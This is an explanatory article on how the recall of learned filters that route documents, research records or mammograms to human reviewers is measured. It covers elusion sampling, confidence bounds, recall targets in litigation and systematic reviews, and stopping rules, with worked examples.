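# Validating learned filters that route items to human reviewers: how recall is measured and what it misses

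## What a routing filter does and how its misses are counted

A routing filter is a learned model that scores every item in a large collection, such as documents, scans, incident reports or bank transactions. A cut-off or ranking based on those scores determines which items people review. Organisations use routing filters when they hold far more material than their staff can read and only a small part of it matters. An item is relevant if a person judging it correctly would conclude that someone should have reviewed it and acted on it. A few relevant items are critical cases, which would do serious harm if missed. Validating a filter means finding out how many relevant items it keeps from reviewers. Lawyers, people who write research reviews, and breast cancer screening programmes have studied this problem most closely.

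### From scores to a reading list

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents in its files that bear on the dispute, and a large company can have millions of documents to search. Under technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers mark some of the documents as relevant or not relevant, and a model learns from their decisions and scores the rest. The lawyers then read only the documents that score above a cut-off, or read down from the highest score until relevant documents become rare, and leave the remaining documents unread.

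A systematic review collects all the research on a question under rules written in advance. It starts with a database search that can return thousands of records, most of which reviewers have to discard on title and abstract alone. For this first pass, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, used a fixed set of written rules where other teams might use a learned model. The rules kept 151 of 1,743 records. The team later ran a second, separately written set of rules over all 1,743 and checked the 250 records on which the two sets disagreed. The first pass had discarded six eligible studies, three of which the team had already recovered by following citations. It had therefore let through 20 of the 26 studies in the finished review, or 77%. Nobody knows how many eligible studies both sets of rules discarded.

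In mammography, the items are X-ray images of the breast. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every examination, although very few of the women have cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used a commercial AI system to score past examinations from the Norwegian programme. They then counted the cancers that would have been missed if nobody had read the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, 107 (1.8%) were in that group. The number missed depends on the cut-off. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports results for two cut-offs in a smaller Norwegian set with 688 screen-detected cancers. Leaving examinations with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have removed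 55.4% of the reading and missed 15 of those cancers, while leaving scores of 1 to 7 unread would have removed 70.8% and missed 21.

### Delay or loss

Some filters only change the order in which people review items. UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026) describes a clinic where a model picks out the women most likely to have cancer so they can have imaging, evaluation and sometimes a biopsy in a single day. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* reports that the model marked 525 women, 12.7% of the total, as high risk, and that their wait for a diagnostic evaluation fell from several weeks to about an hour. If the model fails to mark a woman who has cancer, her diagnosis comes later than it would have if she had been marked, but she waits about as long as she would have without the model.

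When a filter excludes an item, no later step brings it back, so a miss is permanent unless someone finds the item by another route. Other filters vary how much human attention each item gets. In the Swedish MASAI trial, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes it, one radiologist read examinations with an AI score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so a person still read every image. Full exclusion remains hypothetical in much of European screening. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, consider replacing one of the two radiologists to be the most that AI can do at present, given European guidelines on double reading and their understanding that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight.

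Whether a filter excludes items or only reorders them depends on what the staff do as well as on the software. If a team works through a reordered queue and never reaches the bottom, the items there are effectively excluded.

### The four cells

Every item is either relevant or not, and people either review it or do not. These two distinctions give four cells, which here hold invented round numbers for a collection of 100,000 items.

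| | Reviewed | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not relevant | 19,200 | 79,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The 80,000 items in the "Excluded" column are the excluded pool, and the 200 relevant items among them are the filter's misses. Six measures can be calculated from the table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
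| Prevalence (lawyers say "richness") | relevant items as a share of all items | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| Recall (in medicine, "sensitivity") | share of the relevant items that the filter passes to people | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | share of the reviewed items that are relevant | 800 / 20,000 = 4% |
| Elusion rate | share of the excluded pool that is relevant | 200 / 80,000 = 0.25% |
| Missed mass | missed relevant items as a share of all items | 200 / 100,000 = 0.2% |
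| Review burden | share of all items that goes to people | 20,000 / 100,000 = 20% |

In medical papers, "recall rate" means the share of screened women invited back for further tests. This is different from recall as defined above, so "callback rate" is a safer name for it. The table assumes that a person who reads a relevant item recognises it, which does not always happen.

The measures are tied together by simple arithmetic, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, set out in general form:

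missed mass = excluded share × elusion rate = 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.002

recall = 1 − (missed mass / prevalence) = 1 − (0.002 / 0.01) = 0.80

The second equation shows why a low elusion rate can mislead. This filter loses one relevant item in five, even though its elusion rate is only 0.25%. When relevant items are rare, almost any large pool of unread items will be nearly all irrelevant. Choosing the 20,000 items at random would give an elusion rate of only about 1% here, with a recall of 20%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning about missed mass. If prevalence is 1% and an audit shows that missed mass is at most 0.5%, the audit has established only that recall is at least 50%.

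### Why the misses leave no trace

A manager who watches the filter in daily use can fill in only part of the table. The manager can get the 800 and the 19,200 from the reviewers' decisions, and the size of the excluded pool by counting. These numbers are enough to calculate precision and review burden. The other four measures require the number of relevant items in the excluded pool, which is unknown because no one has reviewed those items.

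More reviewing of the same kind does not help. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no procedure can put a useful limit on missed mass if its labels come only from items that the filter has passed. In the example, if the reviewers found 800 relevant items among 20,000, their records would be identical whether the excluded pool contained no relevant items or only relevant items, so recall could be anything from 1% to 100%. Retraining the model on the reviewers' decisions does not help either, since those decisions contain no labels from the excluded pool.

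Mammography is a partial exception, because some cancers that screening misses are found later. An interval cancer is one found after a negative screening result and before the next appointment. Hovda and colleagues also counted these in their million examinations. The unread 70% contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which raised the share of all known cancers that fell in the unread part from 1.8% to 9.4%.

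The filter is not responsible for all 625. Radiologists had read the same examinations and the women had still left without a diagnosis, so the programme's estimated sensitivity falls only from 76.7% to 75.3% when the filter removes the 70%. Some of the cancers may not have been visible. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that radiologists who re-examined 46 interval cancers classified 17% as missed, 41% as true negatives and the rest as showing minimal signs. Follow-up still gives screening programmes some outside evidence of misses, although it can arrive up to two years late, while a document missed in a lawsuit usually goes undiscovered.

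### Searchers who thought they had found 75%

The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron's (1985) *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, a study of STAIRS, an IBM system that retrieved documents containing specified words or combinations of words. The filter was a keyword query rather than one learned from examples. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996) later explained in *STAIRS Redux* that the suit concerned the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system and that $237 million was at stake.

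The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into queries and sent the results to the lawyers, who graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers could ask for more searching as often as they wished. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set this figure as the minimum they needed. According to Blair, they also wanted 100% of the vital documents, which cannot be checked using an average over all relevant documents.

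Blair and Maron then sampled from parts of the unretrieved material where they expected to find misses. A random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large, because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests. If a successful query had required four terms, they looked at documents that contained only three of them, then only two, and so on. They drew random samples from these subsets and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that they were grading anything other than their own search results.

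Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% is a maximum, since there may have been more relevant documents outside the subsets they sampled.

Much of the loss came from differences in wording. The lawyers had searched for the word "accident", which people used when they wrote critically about the event. Those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The search therefore missed relevant documents systematically rather than at random, and some of those it missed may have been the most useful to a lawyer.

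The simplest explanation for why the lawyers did not notice the misses is that they saw only what the system retrieved, and about four in five of those documents were relevant. Blair connects this with the information scientist Don Swanson's "fallacy of abundance", in which finding something easily creates the impression that little remains hidden. The plaintiff seems to have formed the same impression. The defendant persuaded the plaintiff that it had better control of the documents, which was one reason the plaintiff settled. The lawyers were not careless graders, since their judgements were almost perfectly consistent when they saw the same documents twice. The paralegals were not clearly at fault either. When a lawyer personally repeated five of the searches, average recall was 15.2% against the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on five searches.

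Gerard Salton, another retrieval researcher, objected that recall at this level was typical of working systems and even rather good. If he was right, other systems had the same problem as STAIRS. The 20% figure should not be applied to learned filters, which do not depend on a searcher guessing the right words. But a gap between believed and measured recall arises whenever people judge a filter by what it shows them.

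### Random samples and confidence bounds

Blair concludes that an evaluator who makes a feeble effort to find the misses will find few and report high recall. According to IBM, its internal studies had put the recall of STAIRS at 80 to 90%. A measurement that depends on the evaluator's persistence is hard to trust, and random sampling is the usual way to remove that dependence.

In a simple random sample of the excluded pool, every item has the same chance of selection, whatever its score or wording, so nobody has to guess where the misses are. Blair and Maron sampled randomly only within subsets they had picked, so their recall figure is only an upper bound for the whole collection.

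An estimate from a random sample is uncertain because another draw would have produced different items, and a confidence bound expresses how uncertain it is. Suppose reviewers draw 300 items at random from the excluded pool and find no relevant ones. If 1% of the pool were relevant, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), and at higher rates it would happen less often. The reviewers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is no more than about 1%, and a tighter bound would need a larger sample. In the worked example, 1% of the pool would be 800 relevant items, as many as the filter found, so the empty sample is compatible with a recall of 50%. The true elusion rate in that example is 0.25%, and a sample of 300 would contain none of the 200 relevant items nearly half the time.

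The 95% means that if the reviewers repeated the draw many times and calculated a bound from each sample, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. For a fixed collection, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari stress, the probability refers only to the random choice of the sample. It does not cover wrong labels or items that arrive next month. A certificate is a bound that holds with a stated probability under stated sampling rules. Theirs also require the analyst to fix the filter and the audit rule before looking at the sample's labels. An analyst who adjusts the cut-off after seeing which sampled items were relevant, and then reports the bound from the same sample, loses the 95% guarantee.

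## Recall targets: what a figure such as 95% promises

People who screen studies for systematic reviews usually aim for 95% recall, while lawyers in document-heavy lawsuits usually accept 70 to 80%. These figures come mostly from custom and comparison with human reviewers, and the same recall can mean very different levels of protection.

### Where the targets come from

The usual argument for 95% is that human screeners do no better. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, give recall of at least 95% as the general benchmark for machine-assisted screening for this reason. They audited 2,271 reviews from three leading publishers of research reviews. But in 96 of the reviews, software excluded some records that nobody then read, and 57 of those 96 gave no criterion for the exclusion, so a reader cannot tell what recall the teams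 were aiming for.

Shirke, Radke and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe*, a US Environmental Protection Agency-led survey of health studies on a large class of persistent industrial chemicals. They screened until their software estimated 95% recall, a threshold they call "comparable to human error rates".

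Recall targets are lower in litigation. *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) sets 70% as the minimum acceptable recall in its experiments and reports that lawyers commonly accept a review if its estimated recall exceeds 75%. Blair and Maron's lawyers had also set a minimum of 75%.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, also name 75% and 80% as the usual thresholds, but they consider it a mistake to call a review complete because it has reached one. Their main reason is that US federal rules require a reasonable search proportional to the needs of the case. A patent suit that depends on core technical documents may therefore justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.

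### How much human screeners miss

Whether a 95% target matches human performance depends on how accurately human reviewers screen. The largest measurement is in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020), which covers 25 reviews and 139,467 records. Two people had independently screened every abstract, and a decision counted as an error if it disagreed with the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.76%, ranging from about 6% to 21% across clinical areas.

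The 10.76% combines wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions, so it does not imply a recall of 89%. Wrong inclusions must be the larger part. On average, 5.48% of the records ended up in the final review. At least one of the two screeners must have passed each of these, because a record that both rejected went no further. Therefore, at most half of the decisions on included studies, or 2.74% of all decisions, can have been wrong exclusions. The other 8 percentage points or more were records that someone passed and the team later dropped, which takes time but loses no relevant studies. On these averages, a single screener's recall could have been anywhere from 50% to 100%. The data do not include studies that both screeners wrongly rejected.

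Studies that measured human reviewers' recall directly found a wide range. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* summarises three of them, whose reviewers ranged from students to experienced staff. Individual reviewers found between 47% and 90% of the eligible studies, while pairs found an estimated 99% to 100%. In law, Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack in which human assessors found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents.

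So a filter with 95% recall beats most individual screeners in these studies but does worse than a pair. Cochrane, the main publisher of medical systematic reviews, prefers that two people screen titles and abstracts but accepts one if two are not feasible, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. A team that replaces double screening with a 95% filter has probably lowered its standard, even if it cites human error rates to justify the change.

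### Three claims behind one number

"95% recall" may be an average over past datasets that have already been fully labelled. An average can hide poor results on individual datasets. For example, nine datasets at 100% and one at 50% average 95%. Cormack and Grossman tested a stopping rule on several test collections and recorded both its average recall and how often recall reached 70%. On a set of hospital records, the average was 89%, and every search reached 70%. On a set of 249 search topics, many with few relevant documents, the average was higher, at 94%, but 11% of the searches fell short of 70%. For this reason, they suggest reporting the standard deviation of recall along with the mean.

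The figure may instead be a sample-based estimate of recall in the current review. Such estimates can be very uncertain when relevant items are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers read a random 1,500 of the documents that the filter excluded and find 10 relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the 10,000 as known, when that number is also an estimate.

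Sometimes 95% is the confidence level, and the recall target is a different number. Cormack and Grossman's main standard is a 95% probability that recall is at least 70%. A team that wants 95% for both needs much more evidence. If it draws relevant items at random and checks whether the review found each one, it needs at least 59 items with no misses, since the chance of that at 95% recall is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Cormack and Grossman also warn that the confidence level is not the probability that a particular review was good enough.

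### One filter or the whole process

A target also has to say which steps it covers. Suppose a keyword search finds 50% of the relevant documents in a company's files, and a model then finds 70% of the relevant documents among the search results. The two steps together find 35%:

overall recall = 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35

If the search finds half of the relevant documents, a vendor can truthfully report 70% recall for the model while the opposing party gets only about a third of them. Multiplying the two recall figures is valid only if the 70% was measured on documents that survived the search. If it was measured on the whole collection, overall recall could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many of the same documents both steps miss.

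The chemicals survey by Shirke and colleagues applied several filters in sequence to 152,205 records. The first looked for terms linked to human, animal or laboratory evidence and left 48,238. A language model, with its cut-off set to keep 95% of the relevant records, and a check for chemical names then reduced these to 6,682. People screened those in ranked order until the software estimated that they had found 95% of the relevant ones. If both 95% figures held, the model and the ranked screening together kept about 90% of the relevant records that reached them. This figure doesn't count relevant records lost in the original search, the term filter or the name check.

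The first 95% also rested on little evidence, since the team set the cut-off using 100 hand-labelled records. If 20 of those were relevant, for example, keeping 19 would give 95% recall, with a confidence interval from about 75% to almost 100%. As a precaution against losses, the team ran further models over the records it had set aside and sent another 1,192 to reviewers.

In the Norwegian mammography data described earlier, the filter alone kept 98.2% of the cancers detected at screening. The figure for the whole programme, which also counts the radiologists' misses, was 75.3%. Someone deciding whether to add the filter needs the filter's figure, but a woman who wants to know what a negative result means needs something closer to the programme's. For legal reviews that combine several methods, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing a single validation sample from the full collection,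 which avoids multiplying separate figures.

### When some misses matter more

Recall gives every relevant item equal weight. If 30 of the 1,000 relevant items in the earlier collection of 100,000 are critical cases, a review with 95% recall misses 50 relevant items, which could include all 30 critical cases. If the misses fell at random, the review would miss 1.5 critical cases on average and would have about a four in five chance of missing at least one.

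There is no general reason to expect misses to be random. In Blair and Maron's study, the search may have missed some of the most useful documents because of their wording. But critical cases can also be easier to find than ordinary ones if they contain more of the features the model detects. Cormack and Grossman tested this by comparing three stopping rules on 84 search topics for which assessors had marked some documents as highly relevant. Under one rule, the typical shortfall from full recall was 8.4 percentage points for relevant documents in general and 5.0 points for highly relevant ones. Under another, the shortfalls were 1.3 and 0.2 points. The third missed almost nothing in either group and did very slightly worse on the highly relevant documents. They say the experiment was too small for firm conclusions, and being highly relevant to a search topic is quite different from being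 a case that would do serious harm if missed.

One remedy is to set a separate target for the critical class, such as 95% for all relevant items and 99% for critical ones. With 30 critical cases, 99% means missing none. It is difficult to show that the review has met this target. To estimate overall recall to within 5 percentage points, a team needs a random sample with about 385 relevant items, which here means reading some 38,500 of the 100,000 items. Only about 12 of the 385 would be critical. If the review had found all 12, the team could say with 95% confidence only that the review had missed no more than five of the 30, a recall of at least 83%. Even a general audit this large therefore provides little evidence about whether the review met the critical target.

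Another remedy is to weight the misses. Cormack and Grossman argue that a pass mark is the wrong way to score a review, because it treats 69% and 71% as opposites and 71% and 99% as equals. They borrow a quality loss function from the engineer Genichi Taguchi, in which the penalty is the square of the shortfall:

loss = (1 − recall)²

A recall of 90% then gets a penalty of 0.01 and a recall of 70% gets 0.09, so three times the misses lead to nine times the penalty. To handle differences in importance, they calculate recall separately for each category of relevant item, square each shortfall, and take a weighted average. They say equal weights are often enough, because a small category then counts as much as a large one. The next table applies this to the example, with half the weight on the 30 critical cases and half on the other 970.

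| How the 50 misses fall | Overall recall | Critical recall | Other recall | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 critical, 20 other | 95% | 0% | 97.9% | 0.5002 |
| In proportion | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 0 critical, 50 other | 95% | 100% | 94.8% | 0.0013 |

Overall recall is the same in every row, but the loss differs by a factor of nearly 400. The average can also include review effort as a category, to penalize methods that make people read too much. Critical recall is just as hard to estimate from a sample when it is part of a loss function. Someone also has to choose the weights and define in advance what counts as critical.

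### Stopping when the decision is settled

A more radical objection is that recall is the wrong goal. People usually review documents to make a decision, and on this view they should stop when further documents would not change it. Aaron Fletcher and Mark Stevenson of the University of Sheffield developed this idea in two papers in 2026. It extends the complaint of Cormack and Grossman, who gave relevant items unequal value by category. Fletcher and Stevenson instead value an item by what it adds to the evidence already found.

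Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied when to stop reading documents in reviews that ask whether a diagnostic test is good enough. They counted a test as good enough if it detects more than 75% of people with the disease or, in a separate analysis, if it wrongly flags fewer than 10% of people without it. A model ranked the documents, and each time the reader reached a relevant study, a statistical model updated the pooled estimate of the test's accuracy. The better of their rules stops the reading when the 95% confidence interval around that estimate no longer includes the 75% or 10% threshold being tested.

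A test on 135 questions from published reviews compared each decision made after stopping early with the decision based on all the available studies. In the analysis of false alarms, stopping early changed the decision for 4 questions (97.0% agreement) at an average recall of 31%. In the analysis of detection, it changed the decision for 10 questions (92.6% agreement) at 42% recall.

The comparison with ordinary stopping rules is less one-sided than it looks from the recall figures. One existing rule, which stops when relevant documents become much rarer, left about 75% of the documents unread. On the detection question, the new rule left 74% unread, and the older rule agreed with the full evidence more often, in 98.1% of cases. On the false-alarm question, the new rule left 85% unread, against 75% for the older rule, with slightly lower agreement. Because the new rule checks its interval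 after every new study, it has repeated chances to stop on a misleading early result. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that it may struggle when there are few studies.

The second paper puts a price on reading. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, treat each further document as a purchase of information. Their main example is a search for prior art, meaning earlier publications that would invalidate a patent application. A single such document settles the matter. The reader should continue as long as

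chance that the next document is decisive × value of perfect information > cost of reading it

The value of perfect information is how much better the reader would do, on average, by knowing the truth before deciding. If *b* is the current probability that prior art exists, it equals the smaller of two expected losses:

*b* × (cost of wrongly assuming there is none) and (1 − *b*) × (cost of wrongly assuming there is some)

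Each cost is the full difference between the right and the wrong decision. Suppose the two costs are 0.5 each, on a scale where they add up to 1, and *b* is 50%. Perfect information is then worth 0.25. If reading a document costs 0.001, the reader should continue while the next document has more than a 0.4% chance of being decisive. Each irrelevant document lowers *b*, especially if it was ranked high. If the reader finds prior art, *b* becomes 1, more information has no value, and the search ends.

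The test used 500 applications with known prior art and 500 constructed to have none. In the setting that required the strongest evidence before giving up on an application, the simplest version of the rule read 3.4 documents on average and made the right decision in 89.1% of cases. Its average recall was 7.9%, but this appears to count the 500 applications with no prior art as zero. A rule that samples documents to certify a recall target read 2,148 on average and was right every time. After subtracting a penalty for reading, the first rule scored 0.225 and the second −1.898.

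All the errors behind the 89.1% were on the 500 applications with prior art, and the rule missed the prior art in about 22% of them. In this setting it could not go wrong on the other 500, because it abandoned an application only after finding prior art. Its score stayed high because the setting penalized a miss only a quarter as heavily as wrongly abandoning a good application.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed cost of reading. Fletcher and Stevenson use £5 per document as an illustration elsewhere in the paper. At that price, a reading cost of 0.001 implies that the two mistakes together cost only £5,000. The lowest reading cost they tested, 0.0001, implies £50,000. A health service's decision to adopt a diagnostic test can easily involve far more, and higher stakes would make the rule stop later.

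They also applied the method to diagnostic tests, at the lowest cost. In the most demanding setting, a version that weighs documents in batches reached the right decision for 94.1% of the questions, after reading an average of 465 documents at 38% recall. A competing rule trained to reach recall targets achieved 100% recall and 100% correct decisions, but read more than 6,000 documents. Where weak evidence was enough to adopt the test, reading just the first 100 documents scored best.

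### When there is no single decision

The main defence of recall targets is that they need no model of how anyone will use the findings. The decision rule needs a starting probability, a weight for each kind of mistake, and reliable estimates of the chance that the next document matters, which in turn need labelled examples from similar searches. Both papers acknowledge that recall is familiar, easy to test on existing collections, and suited to litigation, where the rules came from. A party searching its own files for documents to give an opponent doesn't know how the opponent will use them, and it benefits if they are less useful. If it could stop once it judged that more documents would change nothing, it would be making that judgement on the opponent's behalf.

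The case for stopping early also depends on relevant items being substitutes for one another. A patent examiner can ignore the second piece of prior art because the first has settled the question. But a radiologist who finds one woman's cancer still has to check the next woman's scan, and a bank that stops one fraudulent transfer still has to stop the others. When each relevant item needs its own action, each miss does its own harm, so a decision-based rule has to count misses and weight them by that harm.

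## Sampling the excluded items: what an audit can prove and what it costs

In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the items the filter excluded. This is the usual way to estimate what a filter has missed, because reading all the excluded items would require the work the filter was meant to save.

### The elusion test step by step

Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a help page for the company's document review software, describes the procedure as lawyers use it.

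1. The team fixes a cut-off. The documents below it that nobody has yet coded as relevant or irrelevant form the excluded pool, which lawyers call the discard pile.
2. The software stops updating the model and pauses all other reviewing, so that the pool stays the same during the test.
3. The team picks a confidence level and either a sample size or a margin of error, and the software draws documents from the pool at random.
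4. A small group of knowledgeable reviewers, usually fewer than ten, codes the sample. The software counts a skipped document as relevant, so skipping can only make the result look worse.
5. The software divides the number of relevant documents by the sample size to get the elusion rate, then multiplies by the size of the pool to estimate how many relevant documents it holds.
6. The team accepts the result and closes the project, or resumes the review, in which case the sampled documents become training examples.

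In the earlier collection of 100,000 items, the filter found 800 relevant items and excluded 80,000 others. If a sample of 2,000 from those 80,000 contained five relevant items, the elusion rate would be 0.25%, or an estimated 200 misses. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 65 to 465 misses, which corresponds to recall between 63% and 92%.

Reviewers who know that every document they see was excluded may expect to find nothing relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, therefore mix the sample with documents that the review had marked relevant and hide each document's source from the reviewer. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares reviewers who can guess the earlier coding to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions, and warns that nobody can bound the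 resulting error. All the calculations below assume that the audit labels are correct.

### Why someone has to read excluded items

An auditor who reads only items above the cut-off sees the same labels whether none or all of the excluded items are relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a 95% upper bound on the misses must therefore be as large as the entire excluded pool at least 95% of the time, however good the filter is.

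Their next result concerns how many excluded items the auditor has to read. Suppose the pool holds *N*₀ items and the auditor wants to rule out *m* or more misses. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of a false all-clear when there are *m* or more misses, and β the highest acceptable chance of withholding the all-clear when there are none. Then, for a pool with no misses, the auditor must on average read at least

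(1 − β − δ) × *N*₀ / *m*

excluded items. To see why, imagine that the auditor reads *T* items from a pool with no misses and gives the all-clear. Now suppose that *m* of the items in the pool, chosen at random, had been relevant. The chance that the auditor's *T* items include any of them is at most *T* × *m* / *N*₀. If they include none, the auditor sees the same labels, makes the same choices and gives the same all-clear, which is now false. Keeping false all-clears rare therefore requires a large *T*.

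The proven minimum holds even if the auditor chooses each item based on earlier labels and reads everything above the cut-off. With 70,000 excluded items, a limit of 700 misses, and both error probabilities at 5%, the auditor must label at least 90 excluded items. A plain random sample needs 299, so a better method could save at most about 70% of the labels. This fraction stays the same for a larger pool.

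The result applies to guarantees that hold wherever the misses are. An auditor who assumes that the filter's scores indicate where the misses are may need fewer labels, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption being correct.

### How many items to sample

The earlier calculation for a sample of 300 with no relevant items works for any sample size *n*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of such an empty sample when a fraction *p* of the pool is relevant, equal to the acceptable error α gives the upper bound:

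elusion rate ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari list the sample sizes the formula gives. Their last column is for a team that wants bounds on ten filters at once, so each bound is allowed a tenth of the total error probability.

| Elusion rate to show | Sample with no misses, one filter | Sample per filter, ten filters |
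|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,058 |

The formula does not include the size of the pool, so 299 items are enough for a pool of 70,000 or of 7 million, but 1% of the larger pool is 70,000 items.

Lawyers often use a sample of about 2,400 instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the number 2,399 to early elusion tests, where it gave a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack object that the 2% refers to the whole pool. In a pool of 80,000, it means plus or minus 1,600 documents, twice as many as the filter found in the example. The actual bound from such a sample is tighter but can still be uninformative. They compare this to asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably none would say yes, which would show that fewer than 57,000 people in the country were diagnosed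 that day. The true figure is about 617.

An audit that passes a filter only if the sample contains no relevant items will fail many good filters. Suppose reviewers have found 950 relevant items, 80,000 items were excluded, and they want to show that recall is at least 95%. They must rule out more than 50 misses, which requires a sample of about 4,560 excluded items with no relevant ones among them. A filter that missed only 25 items has a recall of 97.4%, but it has just a 23% chance of passing this audit. To pass such a filter reliably, the audit must allow for a few misses in the sample, which requires a larger sample.

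### Ruling out a single miss

The required sample grows steeply as the number of tolerable misses falls. For a pool of 70,000 items, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula for a random sample that contains no misses, *N*₀ × (1 − δ^(1/*m*)), gives these sample sizes at 95% confidence.

| Misses to rule out | Items to read |
|---|---|
| 700 or more | 299 |
| 100 or more | 2,066 |
| 10 or more | 18,121 |
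| 2 or more | 54,348 |
| 1 or more | 66,500 |

The last row is easy to check. If the pool contains one relevant item, a sample must cover 95% of the pool to have a 95% chance of including it. Their lower bound is 63,000 items when both error chances are 5%, which leaves little room for improvement. Random sampling therefore cannot give the assurance people want in critical cases, where one miss may do serious harm, unless they read nearly everything.

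The remaining option is to look for the misses directly. Grossman and Cormack recommend extra keyword searches of the excluded pool when relevant documents are rare and someone can anticipate what the hard-to-find ones would look like. Such a search may find a critical case that a random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss. But if it finds nothing, it puts no numerical limit on how many relevant documents remain. It also depends on the searcher's imagination, as Blair and Maron's sampling did.

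### A worked example with 100,000 items

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider a collection of 100,000 sentences, of which the filter sends 30,000 to human reviewers and excludes 70,000. The auditors want 95% confidence in a final statement that combines two bounds, so they allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

They first draw 300 sentences from the 70,000. If none is relevant, they calculate that the pool could hold up to 853 relevant sentences, or 0.853% of the collection, before the chance of drawing none fell below 2.5%. The simpler formula above, which assumes a sentence can be drawn more than once, gives about 855.

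To turn this into recall, they need to know how many relevant sentences the filter passed. They label a random 500 of the 30,000 and find 100 relevant. The best estimate is 6,000 in total, but the lower bound is 4,983. Therefore

recall ≥ 4,983 / (4,983 + 853) ≈ 85%

The next table shows what happens if the first sample contains one or two relevant sentences. The recall column uses 4,983 throughout.

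| Relevant items among the 300 | Estimated misses | Upper bound on misses | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 853 | 85% |
| 1 | 233 | 1,287 | 79% |
| 2 | 467 | 1,668 | 75% |

Finding one relevant sentence in the sample of 300 lowers the guaranteed recall by six points, so the result depends heavily on luck. If people had read all 30,000 sentences and found exactly 6,000 relevant, the auditors could apply the entire 5% error allowance to the excluded pool, and a sample with no relevant sentences would guarantee recall of just under 90%.

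### Low elusion with low recall

The earlier warning about rare relevant items applies to this audit too. If the reviewers had found 850 relevant sentences instead of about 6,000, the same limit of 853 misses would guarantee recall of only 50%.

Two audits from 2026 show that the elusion rate is not very informative by itself. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of fault in the software that runs AI models, began with a filter that excluded 6,729 records. People checked 600 of these and found four that the filter should have kept, an elusion rate of 0.67%. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, had a second reader check 122 of 591 excluded records. Seven were eligible, an elusion rate of 5.7%, more than eight times the rate in *TensorBound*.

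The literature review nevertheless had the higher recall. It ended with 1,522 papers, including the seven it restored, and its team estimated that about 21 eligible ones remained among the excluded papers nobody had re-read. This puts recall at 98.6%, not counting papers the original searches never returned. *TensorBound*'s filter sent 264 real faults to reviewers, and the four missed faults in the sample imply about 45 more in the excluded pool, so its recall was around 85%. The exact 95% interval for the number of missed faults is 14 to 111, which corresponds to recall between 70% and 95%.

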